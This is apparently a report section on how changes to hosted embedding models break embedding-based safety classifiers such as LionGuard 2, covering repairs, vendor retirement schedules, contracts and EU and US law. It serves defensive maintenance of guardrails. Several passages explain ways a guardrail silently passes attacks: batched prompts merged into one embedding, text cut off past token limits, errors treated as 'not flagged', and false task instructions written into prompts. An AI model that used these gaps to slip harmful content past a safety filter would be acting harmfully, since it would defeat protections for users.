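Retraining is the most thorough repair, and it often takes less work than it sounds. Labels apply to the texts, not the embeddings, so a developer who has kept the training texts can embed them again and fit a new head without any new labelling. Mapping is mainly useful when the developer no longer has the training texts, or when many teams' heads depend on one encoder.

Retraining the head recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC in Duan's tests. In Shire and Kim's tests, heads refitted on the updated models separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as the old heads had, with a median change in AUROC of +0.002. Retraining therefore adds little to resetting the threshold when only the threshold is wrong. A retrained head produces scores on a new scale, so it always needs a new threshold and a full new test.

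### A private set of labelled harmful prompts

A developer needs a small private set of labelled harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. Harmless prompts can't show directly whether the classifier still catches attacks, and tampered reference data or a hostile update can defeat checks that use no labels. The developer scores the harmful set before and after every update and compares the share flagged at the threshold, separately for each kind of harm.

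Shire and Kim tried this with 47 to 99 prompts in each of three categories. The check flagged all eight of the stronger test cases in which detection of a category had fallen by at least ten points. It raised no false alarms in 603 trials on clean updates, but they had set the alarm limit to guarantee that. They also designed the check after seeing which cases other checks had missed, so it may do worse on new cases.

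Sets this small reveal large losses but measure them imprecisely. With 50 prompts and a detection rate of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points. The measured loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in only five of nine cases. The set tests only the categories it includes, and it must stay out of training data and public benchmarks.

### What to do on the day of an update

The procedure below combines Shire and Kim's advice to remeasure the false-positive rate after every update with Duan's advice to try the repairs that take the least work first. It assumes that the developer has saved the training texts, at least 1,000 harmless prompts from real use, and the private harmful set, along with the old embeddings and scores for all three.

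1. Keep the old encoder in service, if its maker allows this, and send the new version only test texts.
2. Embed a fixed sample of texts with the new version and compare the vectors with the saved ones. If they differ no more than repeated calls to the old version did, stop here. For a service whose maker may change the model without notice, run this step every day.
3. Score the stored harmless prompts with the frozen head. Count how many reach the threshold and calculate G, separately for each main language and type of prompt.
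4. Score the private harmful prompts and compare the share flagged in each category with the share before the update. Calculate AUROC from the two sets together.
5. If all these figures have held, put the new version into service and go to step 9.
6. If the false-positive rate has moved, reset the threshold on the stored harmless prompts and confirm the new rate on harmless prompts that played no part in setting it.
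7. Measure detection again at the current threshold. If it is still too low in any category, embed the training texts again, retrain the head and set a new threshold. If the training texts are gone, fit an orthogonal map from new embeddings to old ones and then reset the threshold. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after either repair.
8. If the repaired head still misses attacks that the old one caught, stay on the old encoder. If that is impossible, send traffic to a guard model that reads the text itself until a replacement is ready.
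9. Save the embeddings, scores and threshold of the version in service as the baseline for the next update.

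## What breaks when the embedding model is replaced or withdrawn

Resetting a threshold can repair a classifier after an update because the old and new embeddings still resemble each other. That resemblance is lost if the developer switches to a different encoder or the maker withdraws the old one. The new embeddings may separate harmful texts from harmless ones just as well, but the old head can't use them.

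### Why an old head reads noise

Embedding models learn from similarities between texts, and these similarities do not determine the embeddings' coordinates. Rotating all the embeddings preserves every cosine similarity, so it leaves the InfoNCE loss unchanged. The random starting weights and the order of the training data largely decide which of these equally good orientations a model learns, so feature 17 in one encoder has no counterpart in another. Encoders from different companies also differ in training data, size and pooling, so even the best rotation aligns their embeddings only roughly.

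The old weights w are a random direction in the new encoder's embedding space. Suppose this space has 3,072 dimensions and the averages of harmful and harmless texts lie three standard deviations apart in the best direction. In a random direction, the typical gap is 3/√3,072 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.515 or 0.485, depending on which side the harmful texts fall. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the AUROC could be further from 0.5, but it is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it.

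The old head will often classify nearly every text the same way. For example, suppose a linear head takes 3,072-dimensional embeddings of length 1 directly as input, with ‖w‖ = 10 and b = −3. The dot product of w and a new embedding is typically about 10/√3,072 ≈ 0.18 in size, positive or negative, so almost every text scores close to −3. The logistic function converts this to about 0.05, so everything passes at a threshold of 0.5. If b were 3, the same head would block everything.

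Filters that compare prompts with stored examples fail in a similar way. The cosine similarity between an embedding from the new model and one from the old model is typically about 0.02, so a filter that flags prompts close to known jailbreaks passes every prompt. A centroid filter like the one for the Japanese export-control chatbot refuses every prompt, because none is close to the permitted questions.

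### What the developer has to rebuild

Everything that the developer computed from the old embeddings has to be computed again, in roughly the order of the table.

| Part | What to do | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training embeddings | Embed the training texts again | Training texts and labels |
| Averages and standard deviations | Recompute them from the new training embeddings | The new training embeddings |
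| Head | Train it again and compare several types | The new training embeddings and labels |
| Stored attack examples | Embed them again | The attack texts |
| Centroids | Average the new embeddings of the permitted questions | The questions |
| Threshold | Set it on harmless texts that played no part in training | Harmless texts from real use |
| Monitoring baseline | Save new embeddings and scores | The reference texts |

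In tests by Rzepka's group, changing the encoder reversed the ranking of heads, so the old type of head may no longer be the best one.

A database of stored attacks can end up half converted if a team embeds new jailbreaks with the new encoder but leaves the old entries in place. Those entries look valid but no longer match anything. Recording the encoder's name and version beside each vector makes the old entries easy to find.

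Re-embedding a classifier's training texts costs little. If LionGuard 2's 26,207 training texts average 50 tokens each, they total about 1.3 million tokens. At the $0.00013 per 1,000 tokens that gentic.news lists for text-embedding-3-large, embedding them again would cost about 17 cents. Testing the new classifier on each language and kind of harm is likely to take far more work.

The main obstacle to moving a classifier to a new embedding model is missing text. Some developers keep only the vectors and delete the texts, to save space or protect users' privacy. They can't re-embed their old examples, because the new model takes text as its input. They also can't use the old labelled vectors to train a classifier head for the new model, because the two models use different coordinates.

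While the old encoder is still running, a developer in this position can embed other texts, such as public ones, with both encoders and learn a map from the old coordinates to the new ones. They need to create these pairs of embeddings before the old encoder shuts down.

Google's Memory Bank, which stores facts for AI agents to recall later, has this constraint built in. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, customers can choose its embedding model only before they store the first memory.

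### Loud failures and silent ones

When an embedding model is withdrawn, the failure is easy to notice because requests to the model return errors. In the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, a developer reports that requests to two of Google's embedding models began to return errors in early 2026, though they had worked until a few days earlier. A reply confirmed that Google had retired both models.

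Whether such an error is safe depends on how the surrounding code handles it. Some applications treat an error from the guardrail as "not flagged" so that the chatbot keeps running. Every prompt then passes unchecked until someone notices the errors in the logs.

A vector of the wrong length also raises an error, since a head with 1,536 weights can't take a dot product with 3,072 numbers. The quickest fix is to request vectors of 1,536 numbers, which Google's embedding models can return. The program then runs without an error, but its scores are meaningless.

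A replacement embedding model often returns vectors of the same length as the original. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the encoder LionGuard 2 uses, returns 3,072 numbers by default, and so do Google's gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2. A check on vector length would therefore not detect a swap among these three.

Automatic routing could cause the same failure even if the developer changed nothing. Google already sends requests for some retired chat models to their successors. Since October 2026, for example, requests for gemini-3.7-flash have gone to gemini-3.8-flash. If Google did the same with two incompatible embedding models, every classifier built on the old one would break without an error message.

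The one recent case involving an embedding model was much safer. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a site that republishes Google's announcements, reports that requests for gemini-embedding-2-preview have gone to gemini-embedding-2 since 6 November 2026. Google says that both models use the same embedding space and that stored texts don't need to be re-embedded. That is enough for search, but a classifier with a strict threshold should still have its false-positive rate checked.

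A replacement is far easier to detect than a small update. A developer who has saved the embedding of even one text can embed that text again and compare the two. After a replacement, their cosine similarity will typically be near zero, whereas an unchanged model should give 0.99 or more.

### When only the model name changes

Google has two current embedding models, gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2, and released the second for general use in April 2026. According to Google's developer guide, *Embeddings*, their embedding spaces are "incompatible", and anyone who switches must re-embed all existing data. A developer who changes only the model name in a guardrail's code therefore gets the noise described above.

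The guide also lists changes in how the service handles requests. These can damage a guardrail even if the developer has retrained the head.

#### Lists of texts

gemini-embedding-001 returns one embedding for each string in a list, while the new model merges the whole list into a single embedding. Suppose a guardrail sends 20 prompts at a time and pairs each with an embedding in order. Python code commonly does this with the zip function, which stops when the shorter list runs out. The first prompt would then get a score that reflects all 20, and the other 19 would get no score.

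The merged score can also hide an attack. Suppose one prompt would score 3 and the other 19 would score −4 each. Google does not specify whether the merged embedding is close to the average, but if it is, a linear head gives it a score of about (3 − 76)/20 = −3.65 and passes the batch.

Long prompts are at risk for the same reason. The old model accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so a careful developer cuts longer prompts into pieces and blocks the prompt if any piece looks harmful. If the code sends those pieces as a list, the new model merges them again, and the classifier can miss a short harmful passage among the harmless ones.

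The new model may not process every piece. It accepts 8,192 tokens per request, enough for four full pieces. Google warns in its instructions for PDF files that the service silently cuts off anything over the limit. If the service treats lists of text the same way, an attack in the fifth piece has no effect on the embedding.

A developer who re-embeds the training texts in lists would probably notice the problem. In lists of 100, LionGuard 2's 26,207 texts would produce only 263 vectors, and most training software raises an error when the numbers of vectors and labels differ. Live traffic has no labels, so the same mistake would not trigger that error there. Wrapping each text in its own content object or using Google's batch service fixes the problem.

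#### The task type

With gemini-embedding-001, a developer can get embeddings suited to classification by setting the task_type field to "CLASSIFICATION". The new model doesn't support this field, so Google recommends writing the instruction into the text instead, as "task: classification | query: " followed by the prompt.

The guide doesn't explain what happens to a request that still contains the old field. If the service rejects the request, the failure is obvious. If the service ignores the field, the encoder receives the prompt without any instruction. That would do little harm to a head trained on texts without the instruction. But if the developer added the instruction to the training texts and forgot it in the live code, the head's inputs would differ from its training data from the first day, which is a form of embedding drift. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this drift.

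The new format may also create a vulnerability. It puts the instruction and the user's text in one string, so a user can write a false task instruction into a prompt. Whether this moves the embedding enough to help an attack is untested.

#### Shortened vectors

Both models can return vectors with fewer than 3,072 numbers. The old model scales only its full-size vectors to a length of 1, so the developer has to rescale shortened ones. The new model rescales them automatically.

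If the replacement model returns vectors of length 1 and the old model did not, code that already divides each vector by its length is unaffected by the change in length. A linear head also adapts when it is retrained. A filter is at risk if it compares texts by a plain dot product and keeps its old threshold after the stored examples are re-embedded.

Suppose the old shortened vectors had a length of 0.8. Two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.7 then had a dot product of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45, below a threshold of 0.6. With vectors rescaled to length 1, the same two texts have a dot product of 0.7, above the threshold. A filter that flags prompts resembling known attacks would then flag many more harmless ones, and a filter that refuses prompts too far from the permitted topics would let more unwanted ones through.

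### Current retirement dates

The same embedding model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. The dates in the table come from each company's most recent available list.

| Model | Platform | Retirement date | List from |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large and 3-small | OpenAI | None announced | November 2026 |
| text-embedding-3-large and 3-small | Microsoft | 15 April 2027 | June 2026 |
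| text-embedding-004 | Google's Gemini API | 14 January 2026 | October 2026 |
| text-embedding-004 and 005 | Google Cloud | 1 April 2027 | May 2026 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | Google Cloud | None announced | May 2026 |
| Embed v2.0 | Cohere | 4 April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Embed v3.0 and v4.0 | Cohere | None announced | May 2026 |
| Titan Text Embeddings V2 | Amazon Bedrock | None announced | Late 2026 |
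| Marengo Embed v2.7 | Amazon Bedrock | 30 November 2026 | Late 2026 |

#### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. In some cases, customers can pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's embedding models, lists 15 April 2027 as the retirement date for all of them, including the older text-embedding-ada-002. For now, a team using text-embedding-3-large therefore has a firm deadline only if it buys access from Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

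In spring 2026, OpenAI mistakenly emailed customers that text-embedding-3-small would shut down later that year, then sent a correction. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a forum thread about the first email, one developer pointed out that switching would mean re-embedding "the entire history". In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the wider list of retirements, another argued that developers should get a year's notice before an embedding model is retired.

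#### Google

Both reported shutdown dates for text-embedding-004 are correct because they apply to different services. Google announced in its changelog on 3 December 2025 that it would shut down the model in the Gemini API, and did so 42 days later, on 14 January 2026. On Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, Google says a model of the same name will remain available until 1 April 2027.

Customers were understandably confused about when Google would retire text-embedding-004. An early version of Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* gave 18 November 2025 as the retirement date on the cloud platform, and a later version gave no date. In *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a customer describes an email that set a deadline of October 2025, a company blog post that gave January 2026, and a cloud page that gave no deadline.

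The early version also advised customers to move from text-embedding-004 to text-embedding-005. Google Cloud now plans to retire both on the same day, so a developer who followed that advice would have rebuilt a classifier without gaining any time.

Google Cloud retired four versions of textembedding-gecko, one of its earlier embedding models, each 17 to 23 months after release. If other encoders last about as long, a classifier that runs for five years would need to change encoders two or three times.

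The announcements that Releasebot collected up to 3 December 2026 include no retirement date for gemini-embedding-001. Google Cloud's policy is to announce a date once the next stable version is out, with no stated minimum notice. Now that gemini-embedding-2 has been released, Google could announce a date at any time.

#### Cohere and Amazon

Cohere's *Deprecations* sets no minimum notice period either. Requests for Cohere's Embed v2.0 models have failed since 4 April 2026 (*Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B*, 2026). The company recommends v3.0 or v4.0 as replacements, but the two can perform differently on safety tasks. LionGuard 2's head caught only about 2% of harmful Tamil texts with v4 and did far better with v3.

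Cohere has also withdrawn classifier heads. In September 2025 it closed Classify, a service that trained and hosted classifiers on its embedding models, and ended access to the models customers had fine-tuned there. Developers who relied on the service lost both their classifiers and the tool for training new ones.

The rules for withdrawing a model from Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, depend on when the model launched there. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months' notice, though the price may rise after three. These rules cover Titan Text Embeddings V2, which AWS's *Titan Text Embeddings V2* still lists as active. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days.

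Under both sets of rules, customers may lose access to a model awaiting retirement if they don't use it for 15 days. A developer who has moved to a new encoder and keeps the old one as a fallback could lose the fallback this way. An occasional test request would keep the account active and let the developer compare the two encoders.

### Ways to avoid re-embedding

Most methods for avoiding re-embedding come from search, where a company may have billions of stored vectors. For a safety classifier, these methods matter mainly when the developer no longer has the training texts.

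#### Training the new encoder to fit the old one

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, trained a new face-recognition encoder so that its embeddings would work with those of the old one. They added a second term to the training loss:

L = L(h_new, f_new) + λ L(h_old, f_new).

Here f_new is the new encoder, h_new is its classifier head, and h_old is the old head, which stays frozen. The constant λ sets how much weight the old head gets. The new encoder thus learns to produce embeddings that the old head still classifies correctly, which is what the owner of a guardrail would want.

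The researchers report compatibility without a loss of accuracy, but Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* that the method can make the new encoder significantly worse than one trained without it. This is plausible because the second term rewards the new encoder for preserving the old one's arrangement, including its mistakes.

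Only the encoder's maker can use this method. The maker would train against its own head, but a customer's harm classifier may depend on features that head ignores.

#### Learning an adapter from pairs

A customer can instead learn a map between the two encoders from texts embedded with both. *Drift-Adapter* converts search queries embedded with the new model into the old model's coordinates, so a company can keep its stored vectors. It tested a rotation, a simple linear map and a small neural network. The adapters recovered 95 to 99% of the recall that full re-embedding would have given.

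A change that slightly worsens search may harm a classifier more, because search only requires the right documents to rank near the top, while a guardrail compares each score with a fixed threshold. Ridge maps missed the target false-positive rate in all 27 of Shire and Kim's cases with activation probes, even though the old and new encoders were versions of the same language model. Unrelated encoders are unlikely to be easier to match.

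An adapter fitted only on pairs from everyday text can't be relied on to place jailbreaks or coded language accurately, so the developer should include harmful examples. The developer then has to reset the threshold, as with any map.

#### Translating without pairs

Once the old encoder is gone, a developer with only old vectors has no pairs of old and new vectors for the same text to learn from. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for this situation. It needs a collection of vectors from each encoder, but the two collections can come from different texts.

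The method relies on different encoders arranging texts in broadly similar patterns. It trains neural networks to convert vectors from two encoders into a shared space and back out. A second network learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to make them harder to tell apart. Other terms in the loss penalize changes to a vector that is translated and then translated back, and changes to the distances between texts.

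For the best pairs of encoders, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones. That is impressive for a method that uses no matched texts, but it leaves a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4 between unit vectors. An error of that size could move the score of a linear head with ‖w‖ = 10 by up to 4. It is also twice the distance between a long sentence and its negation in SONAR, a different encoder.

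The study presents its result mainly as a security risk, because someone who steals a database of vectors can use the translations to infer what the texts were about. Deleting the texts and keeping the vectors therefore protects users less than it seems to, and it makes changing the encoder later much harder.

None of these studies tested a safety classifier, and no one seems to have published a test of these methods on a guardrail moved from one purpose-built embedding model to another.

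#### Keeping a copy of the encoder

A developer can avoid forced replacement by saving a copy of an encoder with downloadable weights, such as BGE-M3 or Qwen3-Embedding, because no vendor can withdraw or alter that copy. In the thread about text-embedding-3-small, one user claimed that a dozen downloadable models already beat OpenAI's larger embedding model on search benchmarks.

Using a downloadable encoder avoids reliance on a provider's hosted model, but it can make a safety classifier perform worse. On Singlish, LionGuard 2 did far worse with every downloadable encoder than with OpenAI's, and fine-tuning Snowflake's encoder still left it about 21 points behind.

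## Who is responsible when another company makes the embedding model

A safety classifier built on a hosted embedding model usually involves three organisations. For LionGuard 2, OpenAI runs the embedding model, GovTech Singapore trained the classifier head, and the team behind each chatbot decides what happens to a flagged message. If OpenAI changes the embedding model, it has no way of knowing whether LionGuard 2 still works, and the team that notices a failure may be unable to fix it.

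### LionGuard and its encoders

GovTech Singapore publishes three current versions of LionGuard, each with a different embedding model. Version 2 uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and version 2.1 uses Google's gemini-embedding-001, both hosted services. The smaller LionGuard 2 Lite uses EmbeddingGemma, which has 300 million parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card*, developers can download the model once they accept Google's licence.

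In GovTech's sample code, developers who run version 2 or 2.1 themselves enter their own OpenAI or Google key. This makes them the vendor's customers, so any notice of a change goes to them, not to GovTech. Thian reports in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that public agencies can instead use a managed service on GovTech's AI Guardian platform. GovTech presumably deals with the vendor for that service.

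The sample code does not pin any versions. It loads the head by name and runs whatever code the repository contains at that moment. This has probably made little difference so far, because the three heads that GovTech lists on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, all date from 18 November 2025.

The heads of versions 2 and 2.1 take vectors of the same length, so pairing a head with the wrong version's encoder would raise no error. The code for version 2.1 also sends its texts as a list, which gemini-embedding-2 would merge into one embedding.

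Tan and colleagues list reliance on a closed encoder as a limitation and suggest open models for developers who need strict reproducibility. They keep the full training data private because of user privacy and copyright, and have released about 2,100 synthetic texts, or 8% of the total. An outside developer can detect that an OpenAI update has broken LionGuard 2 and can reset the threshold, but only GovTech can retrain the head on the original data.

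GovTech does not rely on closed encoders for everything. Its model list includes two guardrails that detect off-topic prompts and are named after the downloadable encoders jina-embeddings-v2-small-en and stsb-roberta-base.

### Who controls which part

The table compares LionGuard, when a developer runs it independently, with a probe that a company trains on its own language model.

| Part | LionGuard 2 and 2.1 | LionGuard 2 Lite | Anthropic's or Google's own probe |
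|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | OpenAI or Google | Google trained them, and the developer can keep a copy | The company |
| Encoder's training data | OpenAI or Google | Google | The company |
| Date of an encoder update | OpenAI or Google | The developer | The company |
| Head and its training data | GovTech | GovTech | The company |
| Threshold | The developer | The developer | The company |
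| What happens to flagged text | The developer | The developer | The company |

With LionGuard 2 Lite, a developer can save the encoder's files or request a specific revision from Hugging Face. The encoder then changes only when the developer chooses. However, nobody else will improve the frozen copy, and it gradually becomes outdated as new slang and new attacks appear. The developer also still depends on GovTech for a new head.

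Anthropic and Google know before anyone else when their language models will change, and they can test and retrain their probes before the release without needing a contract. But their customers usually can't check whether the companies did this, because customers have no access to the hidden states or the probes' scores.

### What encoder vendors disclose

A developer of a safety classifier would like to know which languages the encoder's training data covered and whether the vendor removed abusive text from it. An encoder trained on little abusive text may represent such text poorly. Training on abusive text isn't enough by itself, though, as HateBERT's failure in the first LionGuard showed.

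OpenAI discloses little about the training data or safety testing of its embedding models. *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced text-embedding-3-large with benchmark results and prices but covered neither. OpenAI's embeddings guide does list one relevant limit, that the model lacks information about events after September 2021. The encoder behind a moderation filter in use in 2026 may therefore have been trained without five years of new slang and coded insults.

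Google has published more about gemini-embedding-001. Its researchers started from the Gemini language model and used Gemini to filter the training data, select matching and non-matching passages, and write synthetic examples. Their description does not include how much harmful text the data contained. *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* (Choi, 2025) stressed the model's rank on MTEB and its results in science, law, finance and coding, but not in safety classification.

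Vendors are better at announcing new models and retirements than changes to existing ones. OpenAI publishes a dated *Changelog* and provides a field that programs can read to find a model's shutdown date, but neither commits OpenAI to reporting every change that alters the embeddings. Version numbers would help. Microsoft's catalogue lists OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as "Version: 1", whereas OpenAI's own page lists a single undated snapshot. Earlier, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* gave separate entries to versions 1 and 2 of text-embedding-ada-002.

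How much notice a developer gets can depend on where they look. Choi's post announced the end of text-embedding-004 six months ahead, well before Google's changelog did.

### What the terms promise

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 allows it to update its services periodically. OpenAI has to notify customers only if an update "materially reduces" the services' functionality. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on thirty days' notice.

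An update that improved search but tripled a guardrail's false alarms would probably not qualify, because the service would still return embeddings as documented. Even if it did, ending the contract would leave the customer without an encoder. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a third-party archive, shows the same termination clause in the version dated 1 January 2026.

OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Otherwise it provides them "as is", without any warranty that they suit a particular use, and makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the output is appropriate. The agreement also bars customers from using output to develop competing models, apart from a defined exception. A company that plans to sell a classifier head as an alternative to OpenAI's own moderation service should check that clause first.

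Neither side is normally liable for indirect losses, and OpenAI's agreement generally caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. For embeddings, that can be very little. At $0.00013 per 1,000 tokens, a guardrail that embeds a million prompts a day, averaging 50 tokens each, costs $6.50 a day. If the customer buys nothing else from OpenAI, the cap would be about $2,400.

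The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or indemnities, and the indemnities favour OpenAI. If a third party sues OpenAI over a customer's application, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs and damages. OpenAI covers the customer against claims that OpenAI's services infringe intellectual property, and the *Service terms* (2026) extend this to the output, but the indemnity does not cover missed attacks. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

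Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) leave most questions of liability and notice to Google's general terms for its APIs. They forbid customers to extract or replicate the model's weights, so customers can't keep a private copy of gemini-embedding-001. They also forbid using the API in clinical practice or in applications that people under 18 are likely to use, which include products that particularly need a guardrail. A guardrail for a children's chatbot therefore can't use Google's encoder through this API.

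OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, which is more useful to developers than anything in the clause on updates. But in October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that this came "without required notice". The policy allows exceptions for safety, legal compliance and specialised variants, but OpenAI cited none of these in its announcement. Releasebot reports that on 1 December 2026 Google gave only two weeks' notice before withdrawing Gemini 4 Argon from its AI Studio. These are all language models, and no embedding vendor seems to have broken such a promise.

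Providers can also withdraw ready-made classifiers. In April 2025, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down its text-moderation models, and it directed customers to a successor.

### European law in December 2026

LionGuard's use within the Singapore government falls outside EU law. A company that sells a similar classifier in Europe has to consider the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the new Product Liability Directive.

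#### Suppliers and high-risk systems

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system, which is the company that puts it on the market, and a company that supplies part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act (text on activeMind.legal).

Filtering text is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, so the article matters mainly when a guardrail is part of a system with a listed use, such as screening job applicants or assessing claims for public benefits.

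An encoder probably counts as a component under Article 25 of the EU AI Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reads "components" as including models. One online copy of *Article 25* lists "AI model" among the things supplied, though the activeMind copy does not. That wording may come from this year's amendment of the act. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes*, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The original act's list of fines omitted Article 25.

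It is less clear what the vendor would have to tell the provider. Article 25(4) does not mention updates, but other articles require a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and its documentation to describe any pre-trained parts from third parties. A provider can hardly guarantee consistent performance if the encoder may change without warning, so notice of changes arguably counts as "necessary information". The date of an update reveals very little, though vendors can object that the act protects trade secrets.

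The high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association.

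The article also exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A provider that downloads a small open encoder therefore gains control over updates but may lose any right to help from the encoder's maker.

#### Is an embedding model a general-purpose model?

Providers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025. They must give documentation to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of its training data. Both would help a classifier's developer.

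The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. Embedding models arguably fit this definition, since they are used for search, clustering and classification. But the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add an indicative test: the model must have been trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and be able to generate text, speech, images or video. Embedding models don't meet this test because they output only vectors.

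Small encoders also fail the first criterion, which is 10²³ operations of training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 300 million parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

The test is not conclusive, because the guidelines allow exceptions and treat a company's further development of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle. Google built gemini-embedding-001 from Gemini, a general-purpose model, so one could argue that the same duties cover both. No authority seems to have ruled on this. For now, a developer should assume that a purpose-built embedding model comes without these documents, though a language model used as an encoder is more likely to have them.

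#### Component checks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check that third-party components, including open-source ones, do not compromise the product's security. They will also have to keep a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of components.

A downloaded encoder that ships with a guardrail would probably belong on that list, but a hosted one might not, because the list covers components inside the product's software. The act barely covers guardrails that a company offers purely as an online service. Because the act concerns only cybersecurity, a blind spot could count as a vulnerability if it lets prompt injections through, but not if it lets hate speech through.

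#### Liability for a defective component

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A digital service can count as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, and a hosted encoder fits that description well. If a defective component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from the maker of either, and each is liable for the whole damage.

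The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of private property or data. If a counselling chatbot's guardrail stops recognising messages about suicide after an encoder update and a user comes to harm, the user or their family could sue the company that sold the chatbot and perhaps the encoder's vendor. A business that lost customers because the guardrail blocked harmless prompts would have no claim under the directive.

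The vendor would have two strong defences. First, it could argue that its encoder was not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect embeddings to stay the same unless the vendor promised they would. Second, a component maker is not liable if the defect lies in the design of the larger product, and a classifier that uses a fixed threshold when its encoder may change is arguably badly designed.

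Even if a claim against the vendor succeeds, the vendor's customer might have to pay. The companies can settle by contract how to divide the cost, though they can't limit what an injured person may recover. OpenAI's agreement requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims about their applications. Whether a court would enforce this after an unannounced update is untested.

### US guidance on third-party models

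The main US guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. It recommends that an organisation using a third party's model have policies for supply-chain risks, monitor the pre-trained models it builds on as part of regular maintenance, and plan for the failure of high-risk third-party systems.

For a guardrail, this means regularly testing the encoder and having a fallback ready. The framework gives a developer no right to information from the vendor. It has force in practice because buyers, such as public agencies, write it into their contracts.

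### Choosing the encoder and changing it

The case for holding the deployer responsible is that it picked the encoder, knows what the classifier must catch, and sets the threshold. OpenAI sells a general service to many customers and can't test their classifiers, because it doesn't have their classifier heads or their policies. An update that improves one customer's filter may ruin another's. The deployer can also detect the damage on its own by scoring about 1,000 stored harmless prompts every day.

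There is also a case for holding the vendor responsible, because only the vendor knows that it's about to change the encoder, and only it can keep the old version running while customers test the new one. A deployer that tests daily may still have a broken filter for up to a day, and one that doesn't know the encoder can change may never test at all. Notifying customers takes the vendor almost no effort, but without notice, hundreds of customers would each have to watch for changes.

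These arguments support different duties, so they can both be right. The deployer should be responsible for the choice of encoder, the tests and the threshold. The vendor should be responsible for announcing changes and for running the old and new versions side by side for a period. Standard contracts currently hold the deployer firmly to its duties but hardly mention the vendor's.

The developer of the head is easy to overlook. CERRE points out that real AI supply chains are often more complex than the roles the AI Act defines. GovTech, for example, is not the encoder's vendor, and it is not the deployer when outsiders use LionGuard, but only GovTech has the data to retrain LionGuard's head. Developers in that position should say how long they will maintain a head and for which version of the encoder.

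### Contract terms and records that would close the gap

Some of the useful terms already exist, though rarely in one contract.

| Term or record | Current use |
|---|---|
| Pinned version | Standard for downloaded encoders. Microsoft numbers its versions, and OpenAI lists one undated snapshot. |
| Notice of retirement | OpenAI's policy is at least six months for generally available models. |
| Notice of any change to the embeddings | Not in the terms of OpenAI or Google described here. |
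| Change log | Public logs cover releases and retirements, without a promise to cover every change. |
| Payment for re-embedding | OpenAI offered it once, in 2023. |
| Release of the weights at retirement | Customers have asked for it. |
| Bill of materials naming the encoder | Formats exist, and EU law will require a general software list from December 2027. |

OpenAI set a useful precedent in 2023. *GPT-4 API general availability* gave users of its first embedding models until 4 January 2024 to move to text-embedding-ada-002, and OpenAI said it would cover the cost of embedding their content again. By then, 99.9% of embedding requests already went to the newer model, so the offer cost little. The same offer would cost far more for a model as widely used as text-embedding-3-small. When customers believed that model was about to disappear, one asked in *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small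 after deprecation* for OpenAI to release its weights.

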